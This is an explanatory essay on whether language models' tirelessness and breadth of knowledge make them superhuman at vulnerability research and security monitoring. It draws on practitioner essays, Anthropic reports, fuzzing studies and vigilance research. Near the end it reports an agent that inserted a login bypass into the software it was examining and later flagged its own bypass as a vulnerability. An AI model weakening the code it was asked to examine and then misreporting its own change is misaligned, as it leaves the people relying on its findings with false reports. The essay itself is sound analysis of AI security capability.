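# Do tirelessness and broad knowledge make language models superhuman at security work?

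## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Computer security is the work of stopping people from using software in ways they should not be able to. Much of it concerns *vulnerabilities*, flaws in a program or its configuration that let someone, for example, read a private file, crash a machine or take it over. Since early 2026, some security researchers have argued that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now match or beat most people at a large part of this work. They attribute much of this to two traits. A model does not get bored or tired, and a single model covers the published techniques of every security specialism, while a human expert has usually mastered only a few.

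### The work and its vocabulary

Vulnerability research means looking for flaws that nobody has reported yet. A researcher reads a program's code, finds where outside data enters it, and follows that data, looking for a place where the program mishandles it. A flaw is a *zero-day* if the software's makers did not know of it when someone found or used it. To show that a flaw matters, the researcher may write an *exploit*, a working demonstration or attack that uses it. Programmers tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the field has sorted vulnerabilities into documented families, or *bug classes*. In one bug class, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up; in another, a website passes text that a visitor typed directly to its database as a command. For years, researchers have automated part of the search with tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed software huge numbers of varied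 inputs to see what makes it crash.

A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. Testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to *CHECK penetration testing* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The skill definition in the UK government's *Penetration testing* also lists duties such as helping to set the scope of the test and writing up the problems with options for reducing them. In security monitoring, defenders keep continuous watch over systems in use. Software collects logs of what machines and users do, compares them with rules and raises alerts. Analysts then decide which alerts matter, a step the NCSC calls triage.

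A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, using tools and reading the results before deciding what to do next. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is its *scaffold* or harness. Whoever runs the agent can set a *token budget*, a limit on how much text it may read and write on one task. A token is a word or part of a word, and model companies charge by the token, so the budget also measures cost. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent typically looks for vulnerabilities at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this as often as it needs to, then either reports a bug or states that it found nothing. An *automatic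 check* then shows whether the finding is real without relying on human judgement. The standard example is a reproducible crash. A *false positive* is a reported vulnerability that isn't real.

Evaluators test models' security skills with *capture-the-flag contests* (CTFs), a format borrowed from human competition in which entrants solve set security puzzles, each with a checkable answer. To test long, multi-step attacks, they build a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network. Some also report a *time horizon*, the task length, measured in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model achieves a stated success rate.

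### The argument from scarce attention

The best-known statement of the claim is the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, which Thomas Ptacek posted on 30 March 2026 under a joint byline with Erin Ptacek. The first-person essay draws on Thomas Ptacek's career, and its argument starts with fonts.

Ptacek learned security work in the 1990s, when the mechanics of the first exploits were hidden knowledge. Within a decade, the best exploit developers he met were talking about the code that draws letters on a screen, down to how font libraries lay out their data in memory and how they were compiled. Fonts in themselves don't interest security specialists, but people put up with the tedium because font code handles data that an attacker can supply, and knowing it well gave them a way into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets.

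Ptacek concludes from this that good engineering and "a scarcity of elite attention" have both protected software. An expert will learn a dull part of a browser because the reward is large, but hardly any will do the same for a router, a printer or a hospital's database, and much of that software has never been seriously examined.

Ptacek argues that models end the shortage. Before it reads any of the target's code, a leading model already encodes a vast set of connections between pieces of published source code, along with every documented bug class. He says finding a vulnerability means matching code against those classes, then working out whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. Success is easy to test because an exploit either works or doesn't, and an agent "never gets bored and will search forever if you tell it to". By his account, researchers had been spending about a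 fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on enormous jigsaw puzzles, and now everybody has "a universal jigsaw solver". Attackers will therefore be able to aim at everything instead of choosing their targets carefully.

Ptacek concludes that agents will "supplant most human vulnerability research". They would not need superhuman skill to do this, because an agent no better than a middling professional could replace human researchers if it cost a small fraction as much.

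The fact that models don't get bored may also matter less to the argument than the essay's most quotable line suggests. In February 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a widely read blog, reproduced an earlier comment in which Ptacek called vulnerability research perhaps the software problem best suited to language models. Ptacek's reasons were that the field has recurring patterns, a large public record of them and quick feedback, and that its problems are searches; he did not mention tirelessness. One short comment is limited evidence, but it suggests that the argument can hold with tirelessness as a secondary reason.

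The essay's main evidence is a conversation with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whose team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, high-severity vulnerabilities. In outline, Carlini ran many separate attempts on the same software and then a second round to test the reports from the first. Ptacek gives the success rate of the whole process as almost 100%. Ptacek also spent a week putting the forecast to veteran researchers. None disagreed with its direction, and some were already running agents over software they had studied before and finding serious flaws they had missed. Finally, Ptacek reports that in fifteen years of paid work, "the most impactful findings tended to be the boring ones", which is the essay's best reason for thinking that immunity to boredom matters.

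All of this is testimony from people well placed to judge. But none of it comes from a test in which a model and a person did the same task and their results were counted, and the most striking number comes from an employee of the company that built the model.

Ptacek's stake in the claim appears modest. According to his short biography, he has worked in software security since 1995, co-founded the security firms Matasano and Latacora, and is a developer at Fly.io, a cloud-hosting company. *The Era of AI-Led Vulnerability Research With Tom Ptacek*, a podcast episode recorded after the essay appeared, still lists him there. He does not work for a company that trains leading models. If anything, his feelings run against the claim, since he writes that he loves the craft and finds some comfort in the thought that its very top might stay human.

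### The defenders' version

Ptacek writes about finding and exploiting flaws. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) apply much the same idea to all of defence, and they treat tirelessness and broad knowledge separately, whereas the popular version combines them. They discuss the many defensive techniques that security experts proposed long ago but hardly anyone uses, because they require too much labour or people who are too scarce. They list five such obstacles and five agent capabilities that might remove them.

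The third capability is "cognitive stamina", meaning that an agent examines many similar cases with the same scrutiny, without a human analyst's fatigue or lapses of attention. The fifth is "multi-disciplinary knowledge". A single security problem may involve the internals of a browser, an operating system, a compiler and a cryptographic protocol. Human experts know only some of these deeply, so an organisation must assemble several experts, whereas one agent can apply knowledge of all these areas at once.

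Ciocarlie and colleagues also match each capability to the obstacles it helps with. Stamina helps where a task demands too much human effort. Broad knowledge helps where expertise is scarce and where each new case would otherwise need its own custom solution. Both help with tasks that are complex in themselves, but they share no other obstacle. Where the difficulty is speed, as when a system must respond to an attack within seconds, the paper cites neither trait, and points instead to an agent's capacity to process a lot of material at once and the ease of running many copies. This is the only source that sets the traits out with some care, and it treats them as two of five capabilities. The other three, which are these two and an understanding of ordinary language, account for a good share of the benefits it describes.

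The support consists of sixteen case studies, including vulnerability discovery, translating old code into safer programming languages, and spotting employees who abuse their access. In security monitoring, for example, even an organisation of modest size can generate tens of thousands of alerts a week, far more than its analysts can look into. Stamina would be useful there, but the example doesn't show that agents have it. The case studies are arguments about what agents could do, and the authors ran no experiments. In the introduction they write that agents "may have the cognitive stamina" to work through large bodies of code, but a page or two later they state without qualification that agents deliver consistent judgements. They do say that agents' outputs vary from run to run and therefore need verification.

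One of the six authors works at the security response centre of Microsoft, which sells AI products. The others work at universities and research institutes or are independent. The funding they list comes largely from public bodies in the United States, Austria and Germany.

### Practitioners and sellers

Other working security people have reached similar views from the vulnerability reports they receive. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for Go, a programming language that began at Google, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that models are "as good as almost any security researcher" and that the insight in a vulnerability report is no longer scarce. He names several technology companies that pay for his maintenance work. Josh Aas (2026), writing on the site of a project that promotes safer programming languages, dates the change to the start of the year. He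 says a model's report was probably rubbish in 2025 but probably contains a real bug in 2026, though the model has often misjudged how serious the bug is. Aas doubts that human researchers would now do more than models to reduce the vulnerabilities in a body of code. Neither Valsorda nor Aas offers measurements. *On LLMs and vulnerability research*, by the blogger devansh, comes closest to the slogan form of the claim. It compares current models to a senior researcher "who reads insanely fast and never gets tired", but adds that the model still needs someone to tell it where to look and what to assume about the attacker.

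Companies that sell the models also make the claim. Anthropic's *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) said in March that leading models "are now world-class vulnerability researchers". In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of which its maker, Mozilla, rated as high-severity. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The page also lists the price per million tokens. In the company's technical account, Carlini and colleagues make an argument close to Ptacek's about attention. They write that some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious, and that models "grind through these tedious steps quickly". Models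 can also search the files that people would skip because they assume somebody has already checked them.

In *LLMs Can Now Find Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Vidoc Security, a company that does security testing with AI, attributes models' success almost entirely to tirelessness. It says models find zero-days through "brute-force patience, not superhuman IQ", and that a swarm of small agents "can out-grind any human".

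These statements are weaker than the flat claim that models are superhuman at security work. Valsorda says "almost any" researcher, Anthropic makes an exception for the most skilled, and Vidoc claims only superhuman persistence and expressly denies superhuman intelligence. People arrive at the flat claim by repeating such statements without the qualifications.

### The argument in steps

With its parts in order, the argument runs like this:

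1. Security work is largely search, and what limits the search is human attention.
2. Models do not tire, so the ten-thousandth file gets the same scrutiny as the first.
3. Models know the documented techniques of every specialism.
4. Someone can check the results cheaply.
5. So models are superhuman at security work.

The first premise is Ptacek's, and it makes the two traits important because a worker who never ran out of attention would add little if attention were plentiful. The second and third appear in both Ptacek and Ciocarlie et al. The fourth matters because a search that never stops keeps producing candidates, and somebody has to tell the good ones from the bad. Ciocarlie et al. observe that exploits are a favourable case because they are hard to build and easy to test, which is not always true of other security tasks. Even within vulnerability research, testing is not always easy.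 Carlini et al. had a nearly perfect automatic check for memory-handling errors, but had no such check when they turned to logic flaws, where the program runs smoothly and does something its designers never meant to allow.

The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. Fuzzers do not tire either, and crashes make their findings easy to check. Yet according to Anthropic, automated testing tools ran one line of FFmpeg, a very widely used video library, five million times without exposing a flaw that its Mythos Preview model later found. Knowledge alone is not enough either, since textbooks can contain the documented techniques of every specialism but cannot be used to find a bug without someone to apply them. The argument needs at least three more premises, which its proponents tend to leave unstated or mention only in passing.

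Repeated attempts help only if the model has enough skill for each to have some chance of success. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan, a security researcher, expects that the number of tokens a group can spend, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its capacity to break into systems. Heelan adds that this holds only if the model has some baseline ability to take in information and make sensible decisions that move the search forward. Anthropic's work on Firefox shows the difference that skill makes. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws it had found into exploits, it succeeded in two cases over several hundred runs. In a repeat of the test, the newer Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

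The attempts also have to differ from one another, since a thousand identical searches would find no more than a single search would. The randomness in a model's output is useful here because it varies the attempts. Ptacek compares repeated runs to pulls on a slot machine, each a little different because it starts from a different place in the code. devansh also sees value in five runs that explore five slightly different hypotheses. One would have to measure how much the runs really differ.

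The last unstated premise is that the task is a search in which a wrong guess wastes only the effort spent on it. Heelan thinks exploit development fits this description almost perfectly, because the agent can fail in private any number of times and use only the attempt that worked. Moving through somebody else's live network does not fit, because a single wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation, so using more tokens does not simply increase coverage. Heelan does not conclude that models will fail at such work, only that success at exploit development is weaker evidence about it. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that do the job of engineers who keep large production systems running, which also involves actions that cannot be undone. If they do, intrusion is probably within reach as well.

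### The main objections

The best-known objection appears in Ptacek's essay. The researcher he rates most highly replies that many techniques have never been written down, so models may produce endless variations on published ones and miss the rest. Jericho, a self-described AI sceptic, largely agrees in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), but points out that most hacking doesn't need high-end methods. His own doubt is about how soon models will do the work reliably.

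Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, makes a second complaint, that Anthropic published its successes without saying how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. He also argues that a tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to use it.

Others object that much of security work is not search. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who discloses that he works for Anthropic, argues that when a large number of new flaws are found, defenders must still sort them, fix them and get the fixes to users. He says their time is better spent redesigning software so that whole classes of bugs cannot occur.

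## What would "superhuman" mean for a security task?

People who argue about whether models are superhuman at security often have different comparisons in mind. Someone who calls a model superhuman at a task may mean any of these:

1. It produces more per day or per dollar than a person does.
2. It does the task better than a typical professional.
3. It does better than the best individual who has the same amount of time.
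4. It does better than the best team that has ample time.
5. It gets results that no human could reach.

The claim about output differs from the other four because a worker whose every result is a little worse than a professional's can still produce more per dollar, if the work is cheap enough. The other four get harder to satisfy going down the list, and the last is also very hard to prove. Experts may examine code for twenty years without finding a flaw that they were capable of finding.

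Most of the careful statements about models are near the top of the list. Ptacek's forecast that cheap agents will displace human researchers depends only on the claim about output. Valsorda says "almost any" researcher and Anthropic makes an exception for the most skilled, so both place models above the typical professional without claiming that they surpass the best individual.

### A published scale

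One attempt to make such comparisons precise comes from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, set out a scale called Levels of AGI. It grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers.

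| Level | Standard of performance | Example on a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | spelling and grammar checkers |
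| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The September 2025 version uses "Exceptional" for level 4, which earlier versions called "Virtuoso". On this scale, a model that surpassed all but the most skilled people would be Expert or Exceptional, not superhuman.

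The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill, which is the right comparison for security. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its yardstick. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most such adults could not find a memory-handling error in a browser, so beating them would not show how a model compares with professionals. "Skilled" still covers a wide range of ability. The median person who has passed a course in penetration testing is much easier to beat than the median person who finds browser flaws for a living.

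Burnell and colleagues also explain why claims that a system beats the best human are hard to establish. One could require the system to beat the top score in the human sample, but a maximum's margin of error is hard to estimate because another sample might have included somebody better. They want people and machines to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools, and they want speed measured as well as correctness.

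Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans in the comparison should have tools, including AI ones. They suggest that this should depend on how people really do the task. For example, they say a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. By that reasoning, it is unrealistic to compare a model with a security researcher who has no fuzzer, and by late 2026 it is also unrealistic to compare it with one who has no model. The comparison is then between a model working alone and a person using one.

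The Levels of AGI scale compares a system with individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that scale, sets a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform, in virtually every field, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine that outdid every living security researcher but did nothing else would not qualify. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. This matters for the argument from broad knowledge, because a model could match one expert in browsers, another in compilers and a third in cryptography, and so cover more fields than any of them without outperforming any of them in their own specialty.

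Whether a machine counts as superhuman can also depend on how much each side may spend. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level" partly because it doesn't fix a budget of resources for the comparison. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) addresses this by giving the machine and a team of experts identical limits, including a cap on spending. The machine's average lead, divided by the standard error of that lead, must also exceed a set threshold, such as two, so that a lucky run doesn't count.

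Without a cap, a model can become superhuman in output because it gets cheaper to run, even if its skill doesn't improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, a figure they call conservative. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years.

A model may be superhuman at one task and poor at the job that contains it, so the Levels of AGI framework grades narrow and general systems separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a performance claim is only as general as its set of tasks, and that "the task set is chosen by the party making the claim". For example, a company could reasonably choose memory-handling errors in open-source programs, which can be checked automatically. Outperforming people on those errors would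 not show how well the model finds logic flaws or agrees the scope of a penetration test with a client.

### An invented example

Suppose a program has 1,000 files and 100 flaws, spread evenly. An expert has time to read 100 files and catches 80% of the flaws in them. Those files contain 10 flaws, so the expert finds 8. A model reads all 1,000 files but catches only 40% of the flaws, so it finds 40. Ten such experts who divide all the files among themselves find 80.

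The model finds five times as many flaws as the expert in the time available, so if the expert is the best in the world, the model has outperformed the best individual in equal time. But the expert is twice as good when both are given the same file. The model also finds fewer flaws than the team, and it would find fewer than the lone expert if the expert had ten times as long.

Reading every file gives the model only a tenfold advantage in coverage here. A model that caught 8% of the flaws would find 8 and tie with the expert, and one that caught 5% would lose despite never resting. Assuming that the flaws are spread evenly also favors the model, because experts don't choose files at random. If the expert could pick out the 100 riskiest files, and these held half the flaws, the expert would find 40 and tie with the model.

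A model that finds fewer flaws than the team may still be worth running. Of the 100 flaws, the team found 80 and the model found 40. If the model's misses are independent of the team's, it will catch 40% of the 20 flaws the team missed, raising the total to 88. If it catches only easy flaws that the team also caught, it adds nothing. The model finds 40 flaws in both cases, so that count can't be used to tell whether it finds any that people miss.

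### Earlier machines that never tired

Security has had tireless machines for decades. A vulnerability scanner checks the computers on a network against a catalogue of known flaws, for instance by looking for versions of programs that have published vulnerabilities. The catalogue holds more entries than any person could remember, so the scanner has a form of broad knowledge as well as tirelessness. But nobody thinks it is a superhuman security researcher, because it cannot find a flaw that isn't in the catalogue. Tirelessness and a large store of facts are therefore not enough by themselves. A model's knowledge is more flexible than a list of entries, so models may not share the scanner's limits.

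Fuzzers are the more interesting case because they find new flaws. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) traces the technique to 1990. Many modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reached, keep the inputs that reached new code, and vary those further. This works best on programs that read complicated data, such as images or fonts, and on mistakes that cause an obvious failure.

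Automated tools were testing software at a scale no human could match long before language models were used for security work. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) describes the first five months of Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL and is better placed than most to estimate, guessed that automated tools account for 80 or 90% of the browser flaws found and fixed. He was speaking in *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), an episode of Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast that Ptacek co-hosts.

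If output per day were the test, fuzzers would have become superhuman years ago, yet experts have continued to read code. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, had ready access to fuzzing, but in its first five years its research was 54% manual review and 37% fuzzing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, a report on a 2019 talk by the team's Ben Hawkes. According to the slides by Hawkes (2019), the team used a mixture of manual review and fuzzing to find many of the more than 200 flaws it reported in Flash, a browser add-on for video and games. In an interview with USENIX (2020), a computing association, Natalie Silvanovich of the same team said that techniques for reviewing code had stayed fairly consistent over the years.

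Fuzzers miss bugs for several reasons. They may never run the code that contains the bug. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a toolkit for handling audio and video, after seven years of continuous fuzzing that had covered only about 19% of the code. A fuzzer can also run flawed code without exposing the flaw, which may appear only under particular settings. In cJSON, a small library for reading data, people had already written a fuzzing test for one function, but a new AI-generated test still found a vulnerability in that function (Google, 2024). Fuzzers may also miss logic flaws, because these may never cause a crash.

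Some missed flaws are simple. Ormandy (2021), then at Project Zero, found that an oversized digital signature could make a Mozilla cryptography library overwrite its own memory. Mozilla had fuzzed the library for years. Ormandy emphasized how simple the flaw was and wrote that somebody should have caught it earlier.

More machines would not have closed these gaps at any sensible price. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two leading fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, then rescaled the recorded times to estimate what larger fleets would have achieved. Twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the size of the fleet. If one more bug takes twice the machines, ten more take about 1,000 times as many. In their illustration, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding anything, and 2.5 million machines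 then find five new critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find at most five more. These figures are optimistic because Böhme and Falk assume that machines coordinate without overhead.

If each input has a chance *p* of triggering a certain flaw, then *n* inputs will trigger it *n* × *p* times on average. Stamina raises *n*, but the flaws with a high *p* turn up early, leaving those with a tiny *p*. For a flaw in code that the test never enters, *p* is zero, so more inputs don't help. The benefit of stamina therefore depends on the skill of each attempt. This also applies to a model reading code. If it has no chance of recognising a mistake, rereading the file won't help.

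Project Zero's recent *Fuzzers vs. AI* separates skill from stamina fairly well because it compares two tools that don't tire. One is BigSleep, which is based on a language model, and the other is the fuzzer Fuzzilli. Google regularly uses both on the part of its Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Only a quarter of the specific bugs overlapped, though dedicated experiments suggest the likely overlap is nearer 60%. Tirelessness can't explain why each tool finds bugs that the other misses. Project Zero recommends using both.

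### Can quantity make up for skill?

A defender of the claim can accept all this and answer that a large enough difference in quantity changes what is practically possible. The ten experts in the example find 80 flaws, but attention is scarce, as Ptacek points out, and nobody would pay even one expert to examine most software. For a printer or a hospital's database, the relevant comparison is between finding 40 flaws and finding none.

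Research on fuzzing supports the reply for neglected software. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) distinguishes deep fuzzing, which concentrates computing power on one program, from wide fuzzing, which spreads it over many. Wide fuzzing uses much less computing power per bug, because it is easier to find any bug in a large set of programs than a deep bug in a small set. A tireless searcher of moderate skill can therefore find many bugs in software that experts have ignored, whether it works for defenders or attackers.

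The reply is weaker for software that experts have already searched hard. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery with two numbers, the initial rate and how much harder each vulnerability is to find than the last. In the model, a simple fuzzer stops finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while other kinds of search still find them after ten years. Extra computing power shortens a search, which is worth paying for only while the machine is "creative" enough to keep finding new flaws. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues similarly that every new tool exposes a further set of harder flaws, which is why fuzzing never "finished" the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE is a security vendor with an interest in hard flaws staying valuable, but the history of fuzzing supports its argument.

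In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says it thinks quantity could matter even for a well-defended browser. Attackers benefit from any gap between the bugs machines can find and the bugs people can find, it says, because they can have experts spend months looking for a single flaw. Making bugs cheaper to find would erode that advantage, but only if machines can find the flaws those experts would find, however many others they find. Mozilla bases its case on what a model has since found in Firefox.

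Zalewski doubts that the number of zero-days matters as much as his profession likes to think. He says attackers have generally broken into businesses by other means, and five times as many zero-days would not fundamentally change security. He expects scale to matter more elsewhere, because defenders could have a model examine everything that happens on a company's systems, and attackers could try every possible way in. Attackers can also be careless, because someone else bears the loss if their agent deletes a database by mistake.

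## Do language models really not tire?

People get worse at watching for rare events within minutes of starting. In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He simplified their job to watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and pressing a button when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. In the results he published in 1948, correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, even though the double jumps were easy to see, according to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023).

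Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. It usually sets in within 15 minutes, and Guidetti and colleagues cite demanding tasks in which it took only 8. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as typically dropping steeply and then flattening out.

It is less clear what declines. Someone who misses a signal may have become worse at telling signals from the background, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may have become more cautious, wanting more evidence before pressing the button, or their attention may have lapsed for a moment. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which caution and momentary lapses reliably predict the decrement, while lost sensitivity does not. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, say that no single theory fully explains the decrement,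 and point to experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced it.

Some of what looks like tiredness may therefore be a judgement that the task isn't worth full attention, like the judgement that kept Ptacek's experts away from printers. "Never gets bored" can mean that attention doesn't slip during a dull job, or that nobody has to be persuaded to take the job on. Ptacek's argument about scarce attention depends more on the willingness to take on dull jobs.

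### Fading attention in security work

Monitoring is the security work most like Mackworth's experiment. Guidetti and colleagues looked for tests of sustained attention modelled on a security analyst's console and found them in only three papers. In the earliest, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders spent four 40-minute trials watching for three network addresses they had memorised and for a graph line crossing a threshold. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes.

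The reviewers doubt that this task resembles the real job. The task left out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense requires of network defence analysts, and it lasted only 40 minutes, while active-duty defenders work 10.5-hour days. The trials show that vigilance declines in trained staff too, but they don't show how far it falls over a shift.

*Alert fatigue* is the security profession's broader term for what happens to analysts who face more alerts than they can handle. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, formally defines it as occurring when at least one of three quantities exceeds what an organisation will tolerate. These are the share of alerts that nobody judges, the share of harmless alerts that analysts mark as malicious, and the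 loss of accuracy during a shift, Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the analyst's accuracy after working for a time *t*.

A tireless worker would keep that last quantity at zero, but the evidence that it grows in real analysts is thin. As evidence, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners. The large number of harmless alerts is better documented. In one large operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

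*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how false alarms affect people's decisions. It analysed the decisions of 51 volunteers recruited through university courses, computing mailing lists and an IT security office. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. Of the alarms that volunteers escalated to a senior analyst, a median of 80% were real in the first group and 33% in the second. The second group also took about 40% longer.

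Most of the fall from 0.80 to 0.33 comes from the lower share of true alarms rather than from worse judgement. Suppose somebody escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 alarms of each kind, that person escalates 20 true and 5 false, so 80% of the escalated alarms are real. With 7 true and 43 false, the same person would escalate an average of 5.6 true and 8.6 false, so only 39% are real. The two groups were right about equally often, on 75% and 76% of alarms on average, and did not differ significantly in how many of the true alarms they caught. A worker who never tired would still see this part of the fall. Stamina would help with the extra time, which is the effect that the experiment shows most clearly.

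Everybody in that experiment finished within an hour. For longer work, Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* reports 361 surveys from 126 operators at the US National Security Agency, who rated their fatigue and frustration before and after operations that lasted about five hours on average. The same researchers' slides, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, show that on a 20-point scale, fatigue rose from 6.2 to 9.5 and frustration from 6.6 to 9.0, and that both began to compound after five hours. The operators' ratings of their own success barely correlated with the length of the operation. All these ratings are self-reported, by people in an agency where, according to one slide, "Failure is not an option", and nobody measured whether the tired operators made more mistakes.

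Code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes before accepting them, is closer to vulnerability research. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 sets of changes from 138 open-source projects and found that later files got fewer comments, even after allowing for factors such as the number of lines added. They then planted two bugs in five short files and asked 106 developers to review them. For half the developers, one bug was in the first file and the other in the last, and for the rest the two bugs were swapped.

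The odds of finding one bug, an overlooked boundary case, were 64% lower when it was in the last file than in the first. If half the reviewers had found it in the first file, about a quarter would have found it in the last. Position made no difference for the other bug. Reviewers also spent less time with the last file on screen. Reading five files of about 50 lines each is not very tiring, so the effect for the boundary-case bug is striking, but one bug out of two is weak support for a general rule.

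A much larger follow-up, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), found a smaller effect. It studied 330,343 sets of changes and recorded which files later needed a bug fix. The share that did rose from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of those in thirtieth. With each additional file in a set, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7%, or roughly 60% for ten more files. But files that received comments were no less likely to need a fix later, so a comment is a poor sign that somebody read the file carefully. The data are observational, and files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in other ways.

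The decline is therefore best established for watching a screen. In work that resembles reading code for flaws, it is either modest or hasn't been measured. Nobody in these studies read ten thousand files, which people rarely do in any setting.

### Fresh copies and long runs

A model's behaviour depends on numbers that its developers fix during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Each run therefore starts from the same state as the last, except for anything the scaffold has saved. If an agent examines each of ten thousand files in a separate run, it won't examine the last file any worse because it came last. The same applies to alerts, so in the notation of Ndichu and colleagues, *t* goes back to zero with each one.

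This is a real advantage over people, and it takes no experiment to establish. It could also weaken one kind of attack. Guidetti and colleagues describe attackers flooding a network's monitoring system with harmless signals to tire the analysts before the real intrusion begins. Agents restarted for each alert would not tire, although the flood would still use up their token budget.

Within a single run, however, an agent's performance can fall for several reasons, even though nothing wears out. At each step the agent works from its *context*, which holds its instructions, the code and tool results it has read, and what it has written so far. The context grows as the work goes on.

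Language models tend to use earlier details less reliably as their context grows, even when all the text still fits. Suppose an agent reads early on that a function accepts only short inputs. Two hours later, this fact decides whether a suspected flaw is real, but the agent may overlook it because it is now one line among many thousands.

The context also has a maximum size. When an agent nears that limit, the scaffold typically has the model summarise the work so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. Programmers call this compaction. Any detail the summary leaves out is gone from the context, and in a long session the model summarises earlier summaries.

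Early errors can also carry forward, because the agent treats what it wrote earlier as fact. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are never repaired, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of being entirely right. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. These figures are pessimistic, since real agents do repair mistakes, for instance by running the program and reading the result. Small improvements in a model can greatly extend the work it can sustain, because a chain at 99.9% per step can be ten times as long as one at 99% with the same chance of success.

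Carlini described a failure of this sort in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. He was using Claude to look for flaws in software that runs websites. Early in a session, the model sometimes adds debugging code that lets it log in without permission. After the scaffold has summarised and cleared the context several times, the model comes across its own bypass and reports it as a vulnerability. Carlini called this the most common way the process goes wrong.

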